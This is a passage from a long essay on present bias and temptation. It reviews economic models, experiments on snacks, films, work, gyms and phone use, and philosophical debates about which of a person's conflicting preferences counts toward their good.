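The neuroscientist Kent Berridge offers a different kind of explanation, arguing that the brain has partly separate systems for "wanting" a reward and "liking" it. Liking is the pleasure of having the reward. Wanting, as he uses the word, is the pull the reward exerts, especially when something associated with it is in sight. This pull depends heavily on the chemical dopamine.

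Much of the evidence comes from rats, which, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes. When Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the animals stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when sugar reached their tongues. Cindy Wyvell and Berridge also injected amphetamine, which boosts dopamine, into a small region of rats' brains. The drug made the rats work much harder for sugar when they got a signal they had learned to associate with it, but it didn't increase their signs of enjoying the taste.

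If people work in a similar way, the viewer's choice could change even though she expects to enjoy the episode just as much and discounts tomorrow just as heavily. Seeing the opening titles at midnight may set off a strong pull towards watching that thinking about the series at noon did not. A rat pressing a lever is very different from a person deciding about bedtime, but the idea fits the common experience of reaching for another crisp without much enjoying the last one.

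A few economists have built cues into their models. Fudenberg and Levine describe a 2004 model by B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel in which cues sometimes put an addict into a "hot mode", where he takes the drug whether or not he would want to in his "cool" state. The model assumes that self-control takes no effort in the cool state and is impossible in the hot one.

### Telling the explanations apart

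Before comparing these explanations, an observer should check that the person's preference really reversed. Suppose a woman can have 10 on one day or 13 the next. She has no present bias, but she thinks any promise has a 30% chance of falling through. A week ahead, both rewards are promises, so she compares expected values of 7 and 9.1 and chooses to wait. On the day, the 10 is in her hand and the 13 is still a promise worth 9.1, so she takes the 10. Her choices match those of the person whose β is 0.7, but she switched only because she learned that the first promise had been kept.

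O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a task that someone must do on one of three days. On the first day it costs her nothing and earns a later reward of 1. On the second it costs 5 and earns 8, and on the third it costs 1 and earns nothing. A naive person with a β of 0.5 skips the first day because she expects to do the task on the second. When the second day comes, the cost of 5 is immediate and the later reward counts as only 4, so she puts it off again. She ends up doing the task on the third day, at a higher cost and for a lower reward than on the first, which nobody with consistent preferences would do, however impatient she was.

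One way to test these accounts is to ask whether the viewer would pay to remove an option she expects to refuse. A sophisticated beta-delta discounter wouldn't, because an episode she isn't going to watch does her no harm. She would pay in Gul and Pesendorfer's model and in Fudenberg and Levine's, because resisting is unpleasant even when she succeeds.

Keeping people's minds busy can also change what they choose. In a 1999 experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, which Fudenberg and Levine discuss, people memorised a number and then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad on their way to another room. With the real desserts in front of them, 63% of those remembering seven digits chose cake, compared with 41% of those remembering two. This fits the idea that resisting temptation takes mental effort that memorising also uses up. To explain the result with the beta-delta model,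 one would have to assume that β falls when people are distracted, which is possible but seems like an assumption added to fit the result.

The same experiment also supports an explanation based on cues. When other participants saw only photographs of the desserts, 45% of those with seven digits and 42% of those with two chose cake, a difference that could easily be chance. The delay was much the same whether people saw cake or a picture of it, so delay alone cannot explain why the picture mattered. Shefrin and Thaler's example of a man who always orders too much in restaurants is less informative because it doesn't separate delay from cues. He would order the right amount if he telephoned at three o'clock, but at three he is both further from dinner and away from the smell of the kitchen. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to change only the delay or only the smell.

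Berridge's account also predicts that if a cue has increased only the viewer's wanting, she will enjoy the episode no more than she would have on a night when she felt little urge to watch it. Present bias alone does not imply a gap between how much she wants to watch the episode and how much she enjoys it.

The two accounts based on costly self-control are the hardest to tell apart. Fudenberg and Levine's model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms if the cost of resisting is proportional to the pleasure given up, but not if self-control gets harder with use. Suppose broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream are worth 10, 8 and 5 to someone in the long run, their temptations are 0, 1 and 2, and resisting lowers an option's value by the square of the temptation given up. Offered broccoli or yogurt, she compares 10 − 1 with 8 and chooses broccoli. If ice cream is also available, broccoli falls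 to 10 − 4, or 6, while yogurt falls only to 8 − 1, or 7, so she chooses yogurt. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, adding an option she doesn't choose can never make her switch between the other two. But such a switch would not prove that self-control gets harder with use, because Dekel and colleagues explain the same pattern by supposing that people are unsure in advance how tempted they will be.

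These models are also still changing. In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) revised their model because the original implausibly implied that making two decisions together differs from making them an instant apart. Many experiments on patience offer money, which nobody can consume on the spot. Fudenberg and Levine suspect that cash tempts people because they have learned to treat it as a sign of future pleasures. If so, an experiment that compares dollars today with dollars tomorrow may measure a response to a cue rather than the discounting it is meant to measure.

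### Reversals without regret

The viewer with a β of 0.7, like the woman who takes the single apple on day 50, need not have any second-order preference or think she is doing anything wrong. Even if she is sophisticated and pays to make sure she will sleep, she wants to act differently later but may have no wish to be a less impatient person.

Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person whose preferences conflict over time, provided that she plans for the conflict. A person divided into a planner and a doer is closer to akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment, because part of her still prefers sleep while she watches. But if resisting takes enough effort, she could sincerely judge that watching is the best she can do tonight.

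Shefrin and Thaler noticed that a predictable reversal of preference does not by itself give someone a reason to prevent it. They imagine a man who shops at three in the afternoon, when he prefers fish for dinner, but who knows that he always prefers meat by dinnertime. Buying fish makes sense only if he thinks his afternoon preference is in some way the right one. A man who over-orders in restaurants has grounds for trusting his earlier preference, because he regularly leaves food on his plate. But if the shopper simply likes the idea of fish in the afternoon and enjoys meat more in the evening, he should buy the meat.

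## How large is the gap between plans and choices?

Researchers ask people to choose from the same options twice, once in advance and once when the moment arrives, to find out how many are like Shefrin and Thaler's shopper, who plans on fish and then wants meat. If people were merely indecisive, about as many would switch in one direction as in the other. When most of those who switch go the same way, there must be a systematic cause, but not necessarily present bias. People may have learned something in the meantime or been unsure what they would feel like, or hunger or tiredness may have changed their tastes.

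### Snacks and groceries

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose between fruit (an apple or a banana) and an unhealthy snack (crisps, nuts or a chocolate bar), to be delivered at a stated time a week later. When the researchers returned, they asked each person which snack they wanted now, without mentioning the first choice. They timed the visits so that people were sometimes hungry, late in the afternoon, and sometimes full, just after lunch.

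| When planning | When eating | Planned to have fruit | Of these, switched to an unhealthy snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% |
| Full | Hungry | 44% | 82% |
| Hungry | Full | 56% | 69% |
| Full | Full | 74% | 62% |

Among people who had planned to eat an unhealthy snack, no more than 8% in any group switched to fruit. Judging by these figures, about half of the employees planned to eat fruit, but only about one in six took it.

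Appetite explains some of this gap. People who were hungry when they planned chose less fruit, even for a time when they knew they would be full. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to the difficulty of imagining a bodily state different from the present one. But people who were equally hungry on both occasions also switched, and so did people who were full on both. They could have predicted what they would want later from what they wanted when they planned. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. These smokers know how strong the desire is, but they expect their future selves to show a restraint that they won't show now.

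New information probably doesn't explain the changes, since the employees saw which snacks were available both times. The researchers reminded people on the second visit that they could have anything they liked, which may have encouraged some to change their minds, but this doesn't explain why nearly all the changes were towards chocolate and crisps.

The gap was smaller when people chose a week's groceries. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (2020), Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger studied 389 shoppers in low-income neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, who didn't know they were taking part in an experiment. The shoppers signed up for free home deliveries and filled a $10 basket from a list of twenty foods, half fruit and vegetables and half sweet or salty snacks. A week later, the person delivering the basket surprised them with an offer to exchange up to four items.

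At this first delivery, 46% of the shoppers exchanged something, but only one made all four exchanges. After the exchanges, the baskets contained fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, mainly from fat. People in Los Angeles typically ate the food over the next few days, so the choice at the door was less immediate than the choice of a snack at work.

Spoiled food could have produced the same pattern. In Chicago, all the fruit and vegetables were perishable and none of the snacks were, so a shopper might have exchanged her tomatoes because they looked worse than she expected. The researchers therefore used mostly perishable snacks in Los Angeles, such as fresh sweet bread, and found a similar shift. Chance events, such as an unexpected dinner guest, should not shift people's choices so consistently towards fattier food. Seeing the food at the door may have made some of it more tempting,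 but the shoppers had also seen the fresh foods at the store when they placed their first orders.

### Films people mean to watch

*Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) compared people who chose several films at once with people who chose them one at a time. Those who chose all at once were mostly choosing for later, and they picked more highbrow films. A second experiment found a similar difference in choices between instant-win lottery tickets and tickets for a later draw.

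The two ways of choosing differ in whether items are chosen together or one at a time, as well as in delay. Read and Loewenstein (1995) showed in *Diversification Bias* that people want more variety when they choose several things together than when they choose each one just before consuming it. Someone who likes comedies best might include a documentary in a set of three films but never pick one when choosing a single film each evening. The 1999 experiments also found more variety in the combined choices, so a taste for variety may explain some of the highbrow films.

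Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, avoid part of this problem by looking at the order in which people watched rental DVDs they had already chosen. They analysed four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian company that posted DVDs to its customers, covering 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals. Each customer kept a ranked list of films, could have three at home at a time and paid no late fees. The researchers used volunteers' ratings of 500 films to score every film on a scale from "want" (mainly immediate enjoyment) to "should" (mainly long-term value).

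Customers kept "should" films longer. Milkman and colleagues estimated that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. They also examined 11,964 pairs of films that customers had rented one after the other. Customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the first film was more of a "should" than the second, and 11.3% of the time when it was more of a "want".

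Present bias can explain at most the difference between these two figures. Customers reversed the order almost as often when this meant watching the worthier film sooner, so most reversals must have had other causes, such as mood or company. The true effect is probably somewhat larger than two percentage points, because some customers had already watched the first film when the second arrived and so couldn't reverse the order. It is still far smaller than the shift in the Amsterdam offices.

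A customer might also have a good reason to keep a documentary for weeks if she is rarely in the mood for one and wants to have it available when she is. Milkman and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because customers who had rented more DVDs showed less delay, and they argue that experience should not reduce a sensible delay. But experience might teach people which documentaries they will feel like watching.

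The researchers then asked 121 people who had rented DVDs why they had sometimes watched a "want" film before a "should" film they had rented first. About 65% said the "want" film had been more appealing when the time came, and 31% said they had been saving the "should" film for the right mood. The more common answer fits present bias, but someone who made her list on a Sunday morning and was tired when she chose a film on Thursday night could give the same answer.

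### Work and money

Tedious tasks make a cleaner test, because people's willingness to do them changes less from hour to hour. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) reports a seven-week experiment at the University of California, Berkeley. Participants copied out blurred Greek letters and completed rows in Tetris, and they received $100 at the end if they finished all their assigned work. In the first week, they divided tasks between the second and third weeks. The exchange rate varied, so that each task done in the second week replaced between half a task and one and a half tasks in the third. In the second week they divided the tasks again, and a random draw determined which of their decisions they had to carry out.

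Everyone had to do ten tasks of each kind before each decision, so they already knew how dull the work was when they planned ahead. The 80 people in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the second week when they planned ahead, but only 24.1 when that week came. This drop of about 9% corresponds to a β of 0.89, where 1 would mean no present bias.

The same people showed much less present bias when they divided money between dates, with a β of 0.97 or 0.99 depending on which choices the estimate included. This is unsurprising, because someone who can borrow or draw on savings has little reason to care whether $20 arrives today or in three weeks. People's present bias about money was also almost unrelated to their present bias about work.

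The midnight viewer would abandon her plan only if her β were below about 0.77. With a β of 0.89, she would value a night's sleep worth 13 at about 11.6 and choose it over an episode worth 10. But people differ a good deal from the average. In this experiment, 56% showed present bias about work, while 29% showed the opposite bias and did more of the work early than they had planned.

Optimism could produce the same result without any change in preferences. Suppose a participant always expects the coming weeks to be quieter than they are. In the first week, she plans a lot of work for the second. When the second week is busy, she moves some of the work to the third, which she still expects to be quiet. The economist Matthew Gibson and his co-authors used another experiment with real tasks to separate these explanations. They looked at how people respond to information about their own past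 choices and found that present bias could not be the only cause of the inconsistency. The results were consistent with optimism. An optimist's plan rests on a mistake about how busy she will be, so it may be a worse guide to what she wants than the choice she makes once she knows.

A more recent experiment suggests that the usual methods may understate present bias. Reddinger (2025) had people divide about thirty to fifty minutes of work between two weeks, and compared the choices they made two days ahead with those they made when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when a choice was certain to take effect. In *Working Over Time*, as in many economic experiments, each decision had only a small chance of taking effect, whereas the viewer knows the episode will start if she presses play.

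*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. In every experiment, people divided a budget of money or work between an earlier and a later date. The average β was about 0.95 overall, close to 1 for money, and between 0.88 and 0.91 for work, depending on the statistical model.

Imai and colleagues also found signs that researchers report results selectively. Less precise estimates tended to show more present bias, which could happen if imprecise studies that found none were less likely to be published. Two ways of correcting for this put β for work at 0.90 and 0.93. A third put it at 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from no present bias. The estimates for work came from only nine studies, so all three figures are tentative.

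Differences between individuals may be more informative than the average. In *Time Preferences and Food Choice*, Brownback, Imas and Kuhn used just two questions, with real rewards, to measure how strongly people favoured the present. The answers predicted people's food choices well in a field experiment that tracked their grocery shopping.

### Gyms and phones

Outside experiments, researchers can rarely observe people making the same choice both in advance and in the moment, so they usually have to infer the plan from something else. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier inferred it from the contracts people signed at three American health clubs. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went about 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit.

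Many of these members presumably expected to go more often than they did, as a naive person with present bias would. A sophisticated person might also choose the flat fee deliberately, because going is easier when each extra visit is free. But people who overestimated their free time would make the same mistake as the naive ones, and some may just dislike paying at the door. Milkman and colleagues point out that the data don't directly show anyone reversing a preference.

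Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied phone use more directly in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their screen time. Some of them could also use the app to set themselves daily limits. Over twelve weeks, people with this option spent about 22 minutes (16%) less per day on social media, browsing and video apps, although nobody paid them to cut down. The researchers did pay some other participants to cut down for a few weeks, and they kept using their phones less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly a habit.

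The participants already knew their phones well, and those without limits also had the recording app, so new information can't easily explain the effect of the limits. Some people may have set limits because they thought the researchers wanted them to, but this alone seems unlikely to have kept their use down for three months. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song use an economic model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This estimate is less certain than the measured fall in use because it depends on assumptions about how people would behave without those problems. It also applies to apps whose makers design feeds to keep people using them, so there is no reason to expect the same figure for an activity such as gardening.

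### What demand for commitment shows

Even a clear reversal doesn't show which preference a person sides with. An employee who planned to eat an apple and then took a chocolate bar might regard either choice as the mistake. To find out, economists have studied the demand for commitment devices, which let people restrict or penalise their own later choices. Examples include the limits in the phone experiment and savings accounts that block withdrawals until a certain date.

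Someone who expects her preferences to stay the same gains nothing from a restriction on her later choices, since she would do what she wants anyway. If she thinks she may learn something useful before the time comes, a restriction could hurt her. So she has a reason to accept one only if she expects to be tempted and wants to keep to her plan. If the people who later change their plans are also the ones who ask for restrictions, this is some evidence that they see the change as a failure, not just a response to new information.

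Augenblick and colleagues found that people who cut more of their planned work were more likely to favour their advance decisions when given the choice. In the fourth week of their experiment, participants chose whether the random draw would favour their advance decisions or their later ones. When the choice was free, 59% favoured the advance decisions. In the second week, these people had cut an average of 3.6 tasks from their planned work when it arrived, compared with 0.9 for the others. In a savings experiment in the Philippines by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, which Milkman and colleagues describe, women who showed more present bias in hypothetical questions were also more likely to take an account that restricted them.

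But few people at Berkeley would pay for commitment. When it cost 25 cents, 91% preferred to stay flexible, and when flexibility cost 25 cents, 90% preferred commitment. Augenblick and colleagues warn that their method may have been too crude to measure such small amounts. Still, 59% isn't far above chance, and most people's preference seems to have been weak.

The grocery experiment found the opposite pattern. Before a later delivery, Sadoff and colleagues asked the shoppers whether they wanted another chance to make exchanges or would rather commit to their orders. Overall, 53% chose to commit, including 60% of those who had changed nothing at the first delivery and 44% of those who had made exchanges. Offering this commitment had no detectable effect on the food people ended up with, since most who accepted it would have kept to their orders anyway.

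Sadoff and colleagues suggest that the people with the greatest self-control problems may be the least aware of them. Optimistic people might also refuse to commit, because they expect the next week to go to plan and see no need for a restriction. But some shoppers may have understood themselves well. A woman who was glad she had swapped her carrots for sweet bread would sensibly want the chance to do it again. Her refusal to commit would then show that she endorses the choice she made at the door.

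People may also accept commitment for reasons other than self-control. In Chicago, the researchers asked shoppers whether they wanted the delivery person to bring extra items, and some may have said no to save him trouble. The script in Los Angeles made clear that it was no trouble either way.

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) report an experiment with 1,248 gym members. They offered some contracts that penalised people for going to the gym too rarely and others that penalised them for going too often. Neither kind offered any financial gain. Many people took the first kind, and it increased their attendance. But about half of those who took a contract to go more also took a contract to go less.

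Someone who wanted help exercising more would have little reason to want a penalty for exercising as well. Many of the people who accepted both contracts probably did not understand the offer, chose more or less at random, or felt that they ought to say yes. Whether people took a contract also had little connection with how time-inconsistent they were. Information that made people more aware of their inconsistency reduced demand for contracts, when it should have increased demand if people were taking them because they understood their own weakness.

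Some commitments can still be meaningful despite these results. People in the phone experiment had to set their own limits, and they went on to use their phones less. But accepting a contract once, when a researcher offers it, is weak evidence about which preference a person endorses. It also shows only what the person wanted when planning. None of these experiments asked people, while they were tempted, how much they would pay to remove a restriction they had chosen earlier.

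### Asking people which choice they endorse

Researchers have very rarely shown people both of their choices and asked which one they stand by. Milkman and colleagues asked renters why they had watched films out of order, but someone can explain a choice without approving of it. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman ended their paper by asking whether choosing films together or one at a time comes closer to what people "really" want, but did not answer. None of the experiments on snacks, groceries, films or work asked people about their second-order preferences, such as whether they wished they found chocolate less tempting.

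Sadoff and colleagues tried to determine statistically which basket was better for each shopper. They estimated how much shoppers valued different features of food, using only items that people had chosen both times or left both times, and used these values to compare each person's two baskets. By this measure, the exchanges left half of the inconsistent shoppers worse off, so the original order was no safer a guide than the final basket. The shoppers themselves might have disagreed with the researchers' assessment.

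In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck directly compared the rules people want to follow with the choices they make, though they studied choices about risk, not time. Participants in their laboratory experiment first reported which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, such as the rule that a person who prefers A to B, and B to C, should also prefer A to C. They then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had accepted, the researchers showed them the conflict and let them change their choices, give up the rule or leave the conflict as it was. Many people wanted to follow the standard rules of rational choice, and many revised their choices to fit them.

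People who revised their choices had received no new information about the lotteries, so they apparently regarded the original choices as mistakes. Researchers could use the same method for plans, by showing the Amsterdam employee his apple and his chocolate bar and asking which choice he would correct. They would have to decide when to ask him, because he might answer differently before the snack and an hour after it. Many employees gave something like an answer when Read and van Leeuwen returned with the snacks, saying they felt they should take what they had originally chosen. The researchers told them they could have whatever they wanted.

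## Which of two conflicting preferences counts towards a person's good?

An employee plans to eat an apple but then takes a chocolate bar. A friend who wants to bring him the snack that is better for him has to decide which of the two choices to go by. Anyone who thinks a person's good depends on what they want has the same problem whenever those wants conflict.

### Parfit's addict

Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines giving someone an addictive drug. Every morning, she wakes with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire isn't unpleasant in itself, but it becomes very painful if she doesn't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit gives her ample supplies, so this never happens. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of her life goes on as before.

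On what Parfit calls a summative theory, a person's life goes better the more of her desires are satisfied and the fewer are unsatisfied, with each desire weighted by its strength. Suppose an addict's desire for her drug each morning has a strength of 10, and she satisfies it. She also wishes, with a strength of only 2, that she weren't an addict, because she dislikes depending on anything and has to remember to carry the drug. Even if this unsatisfied wish is counted again every day, she gains 8 a day, or 2,920 a year. The theory therefore implies that Parfit has done her a great favour by making her an addict, which is very hard to believe.

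An obvious way to settle the conflict is to ignore any desire that the person would prefer not to have. Second-order preferences would then determine which first-order desires count. Parfit rejects this view using an example about pain. A man in agony has a strong desire not to be in that state. He would prefer not to have this desire, because he wouldn't be in pain if he didn't dislike the state he was in. If the desire doesn't count, his agony isn't bad for him, which is absurd.

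A test based on Frankfurt's narrower idea of a second-order volition works better for pain. The man wants his desire for relief to move him to the medicine cabinet, so that desire would still count. But every morning the addict also wants her craving to move her to take the drug, because she will be in pain if she doesn't. The test would therefore count her craving too, and her life would again seem to have improved.

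Parfit's own solution is to count only *global* preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict would have preferred not to become addicted, and she would now prefer to be cured. She took her morning desires into account when forming these preferences, so those desires don't count separately. Parfit also compares fifty superb years with an unlimited number of years that are barely worth living. On a theory that adds up satisfied desires, the second life is better if it is long enough, but most people who considered the two lives as wholes would probably choose the first.

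Under a global theory, the midnight viewer's good depends on how she wants her evenings to go over the coming year. If she wants to be well rested, that preference counts, however strongly she wants to keep watching on any particular night. This may not settle what she should do tonight, because she might want a year with plenty of sleep and a few late nights, and tonight could be one of them.

She also can't find out just by waiting to see whether she regrets her choice. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, when he would regret neither choice. If a lack of regret showed that his choice was the better one, each evening would be better than the other. He suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case.

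### Four answers to the midnight problem

Economists often set present bias aside when judging what is good for a person, an approach known as the long-run criterion. Without the extra weight the viewer gives the episode at midnight, it is worth 10 to her and sleep is worth 13, so sleep is better for her. The criterion is attractive because the extra weight goes to whatever is immediate, and she would not have given it to this episode a week earlier.

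However, the criterion assumes that the extra weight is an error. The effort of resisting temptation may explain her choices instead, as in Fudenberg and Levine's model. If so, she would have been best off never facing the temptation, but once she faces it, she is better off watching.

A second answer is that her informed preference counts. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Parfit quotes, considered defining a person's good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and adequately imagined them. This definition handles mistakes of fact well. If the viewer thinks a ninety-minute episode lasts twenty minutes, her informed preference may be for sleep. But on most nights she knows the relevant facts both at noon and at midnight. At noon she may fail to imagine the pleasure of the episode, and at midnight she may fail to imagine the tired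 morning. Requiring her to be calm as well would come close to choosing the noon preference by definition.

Informed preferences can also be bizarre or cruel. Parfit discusses John Rawls's example of a man who would rather count blades of grass than do important mathematics, and adds a man who most wants to hurt other people without anyone finding out. Sidgwick rejected the definition and required a person's desires to be in harmony with reason. *Objective list* theories go further and count things such as knowledge and being a good parent as good for people whether or not they want them. On these theories, neither the viewer's noon preference nor her midnight preference makes anything good for her, so there is no need to choose between them.

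Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try not to favour some of a person's choices over others. They distinguish the options from the conditions in which she chooses, such as the time of day or which option is the default. She *unambiguously* chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions. Only unambiguous choices count towards her good. They show that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

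The viewer chooses sleep a week ahead and the episode at midnight, so the rule ranks neither above the other. How often this happens depends on how strong her present bias is. With a β of 0.7, she would choose sleep both times if sleep were worth more than about 14.3, and the episode both times if sleep were worth less than 10. The rule gives no ranking only when sleep is worth between 10 and about 14.3. With a β of 0.89, the figure Augenblick and colleagues found for work, that range would shrink to between 10 and about 11.2.

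Bernheim and Rangel's rule can also give only a range of values when a person puts two different prices on the same thing. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* describes a 1990 experiment in which students who could choose either a coffee mug or money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Students who already had the mug and could sell it typically valued it at $7.12. If one person gave both answers, the rule would imply only that the mug was worth somewhere between these amounts to her.

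Someone could deny that the viewer's choices conflict, because sleep chosen at noon and sleep chosen at midnight are different options. Bernheim and Rangel reply that her choices would then be useless to anyone deciding on her behalf. That person could give her sleep, but not sleep she had chosen at noon. They could give her a red car, though, because its color doesn't depend on who chooses it.

The rule can rank more options if an economist excludes some choices as poor evidence. Bernheim and Rangel write that someone might distrust the viewer's midnight choice because self-control often fails when a reward is close, while someone else might distrust the noon choice because people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment. They accept that choices alone cannot settle this disagreement.

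A fourth answer is to count the momentary choice. This may seem too indulgent when the choice is about television, but it is more persuasive in an example that Johanna Thoma takes from Chrisoula Andreou in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). A woman calmly makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. She is surely a better judge of the pain once she can feel it. Still, the momentary choice can't always be the one to count, because people in the moment sometimes have their facts wrong.

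### Is giving in irrational by her own lights?

An earlier preference can't count for more simply because it came first, or nobody could ever change her mind for the better. Some philosophers have instead tried to show that people who give in to temptation do worse by their own standards. Thoma tests their arguments with the example of someone who streams a series during her coffee break and whose preferences change as the break goes on.

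| Time | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the break | One episode | None | Two episodes |
| After one episode | Two episodes | One episode | None |
| After two episodes | One episode | None | Two episodes |

If she foresees that one episode will lead to two, she will watch none, because at the start she prefers none to two. But she prefers one episode to none at every point in the break. Someone who could stop after the first would seem to do better by her own preferences.

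The philosopher David Gauthier argued that a person should judge ways of deciding rather than individual actions. Someone who keeps her resolutions can watch one episode instead of none, so she should keep her resolution to stop after one, even when she is tempted. Thoma replies that after the first episode, the viewer no longer thinks this way of deciding is best, because her preferences now favor one that would let her watch another. Gauthier also noted that a tempted person often still wants to resist similar temptations in future. But she may most want to make an exception today, and pursuing her ends efficiently doesn't require her to treat today like every other day.

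Edward McClennen compared resisting temptation to cooperation between a person's earlier and later selves. Both prefer one episode to none, so both gain if the later self keeps the resolution. Thoma answers that if the selves are like separate people, the later one never agreed to anything. She is like a farmer who comes back from a rest to find that a neighbour has harvested the other half of his field and expects help in return. It might be kind to help, but it isn't irrational to refuse. If the selves are one person, she has changed her mind. Holding her to her resolution would be like insisting on helping a neighbour who no longer wants help.

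Both replies assume that a person's present preferences between options are the standard for judging what is rational for her. Thoma thinks this is probably wrong, because a preference can misrepresent what the person cares about. In *Preferences: What We Can and Can’t Do with Them* (2024), she explains that people usually start from their attitudes to particular features, such as less pain or more money, and only later form a preference between whole options. They can make mistakes in doing so, and someone has clearly made a mistake if she prefers an option that she herself considers worse in one respect and better in none.

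If the woman on her coffee break cares about her work and the series as she did before, and these concerns favour stopping, then her preference for a second episode is a mistake by her own standards. If her concerns have changed, it isn't a mistake. Thoma suggests that if a tempting preference passes quickly, that may be evidence that the person was only briefly confused. But a temporary preference can also be the more accurate one, as it may be when a woman wants an epidural during labour and returns to her old view once the pain has gone. Sometimes a person's concerns may permit either ranking. She then has a reason to stick to one, because switching could leave her with no episode at all.

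### Is there a rational agent inside the person?

Thoma's view depends on there being a fact about what a person's concerns favour when they conflict. Many economists assume there is one and try to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes, which Hausman calls *preference purification*. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised *nudging* people towards better choices, describe the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Their best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food the director displays most prominently.

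In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden imagine a customer called Joe, who takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is at the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but perfect knowledge, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. He still has to decide how much each of these matters, and there may be no correct answer. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning when he takes whatever is at the front, as Joe does, and removing Joe's errors would not reveal a hidden preference for fruit.

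Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden conclude that economists treat people as though each had a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists can explain Joe's choices by what catches his attention, and they have no evidence of an inner agent who ignores the display. The three writers still accept that some choices are mistakes. A household that overpays for identical electricity has an objective reason to switch, but Joe has no such reason to choose fruit.

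Hausman replied that people can often identify a purified preference without assuming an inner agent. In Hausman's view, if Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he would prefer fruit when thinking rationally. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answer with a fuller description of Joe. He cares about his health and his looks, but he also values small pleasures and thinks people should sometimes be spontaneous. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. If someone asked Joe which situation brings out his true self, his answer might also depend on where he was at the time.

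This objection is strong against the claim that everyone has a complete set of hidden preferences, but weaker against the claim that some people have a few. If Joe regretted the cake in the cafeteria too, even while eating it, we would have little reason to doubt that he preferred the fruit.

### What coherence would require

Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, proposes defining purified preferences without an inner agent, as the preferences a person would have if her attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. The definition doesn't depend on how she would arrive at them. Beck compares purification to tidying a room, whereas the critics' picture is more like peeling an onion to reach something inside.

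To be coherent, a person who intends an end must also intend any means that she believes is both necessary for it and up to her. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and knows that he can choose either. He is incoherent if he intends to have the cake. He would be coherent if he intended to have the fruit instead, so on Beck's account, his purified preference is for fruit.

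The argument relies on Joe's belief that staying healthy requires fruit on this occasion. But one slice of cake won't ruin his health, just as one late night won't ruin the viewer's year. Even when attitudes do conflict, there may be several equally small ways to make them coherent, a problem of underdetermination that Beck recognises. For example, if the viewer believes that she must go to bed now to be fresh tomorrow, she could either go to bed or give up the aim of being fresh.

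The statistician Leonard Savage found such a conflict in himself. He preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together these preferences violated the axioms of his own theory. When he redescribed the gambles as lotteries with a hundred numbered tickets, he reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error, although reversing the first instead would have satisfied the axioms equally well.

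Coherence helps even less when preferences change over time, because the requirement about means and ends applies to the attitudes a person holds at one time. A viewer who sincerely ranks sleep first at noon and the episode first at midnight may be coherent both times. Beck's account could then be grounds for discounting her choice on nights when she acts against her own judgment, but not on nights when her judgment changes too.

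Beck also has to explain why preferences that a person doesn't have should matter to her welfare. Following Hausman and Michael McPherson, he suggests that preferences are only evidence of what is good for someone. They are good evidence when they concern her own welfare, rest on the relevant facts and are free of rational flaws. On this view, a hypothetical preference may indicate what would make her life better, even though satisfying that preference isn't what makes it better. So if the viewer wants sleep only for the sake of her patients, her preference may be informed and coherent without showing that sleep is better for *her*.

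### Opportunity instead of preference

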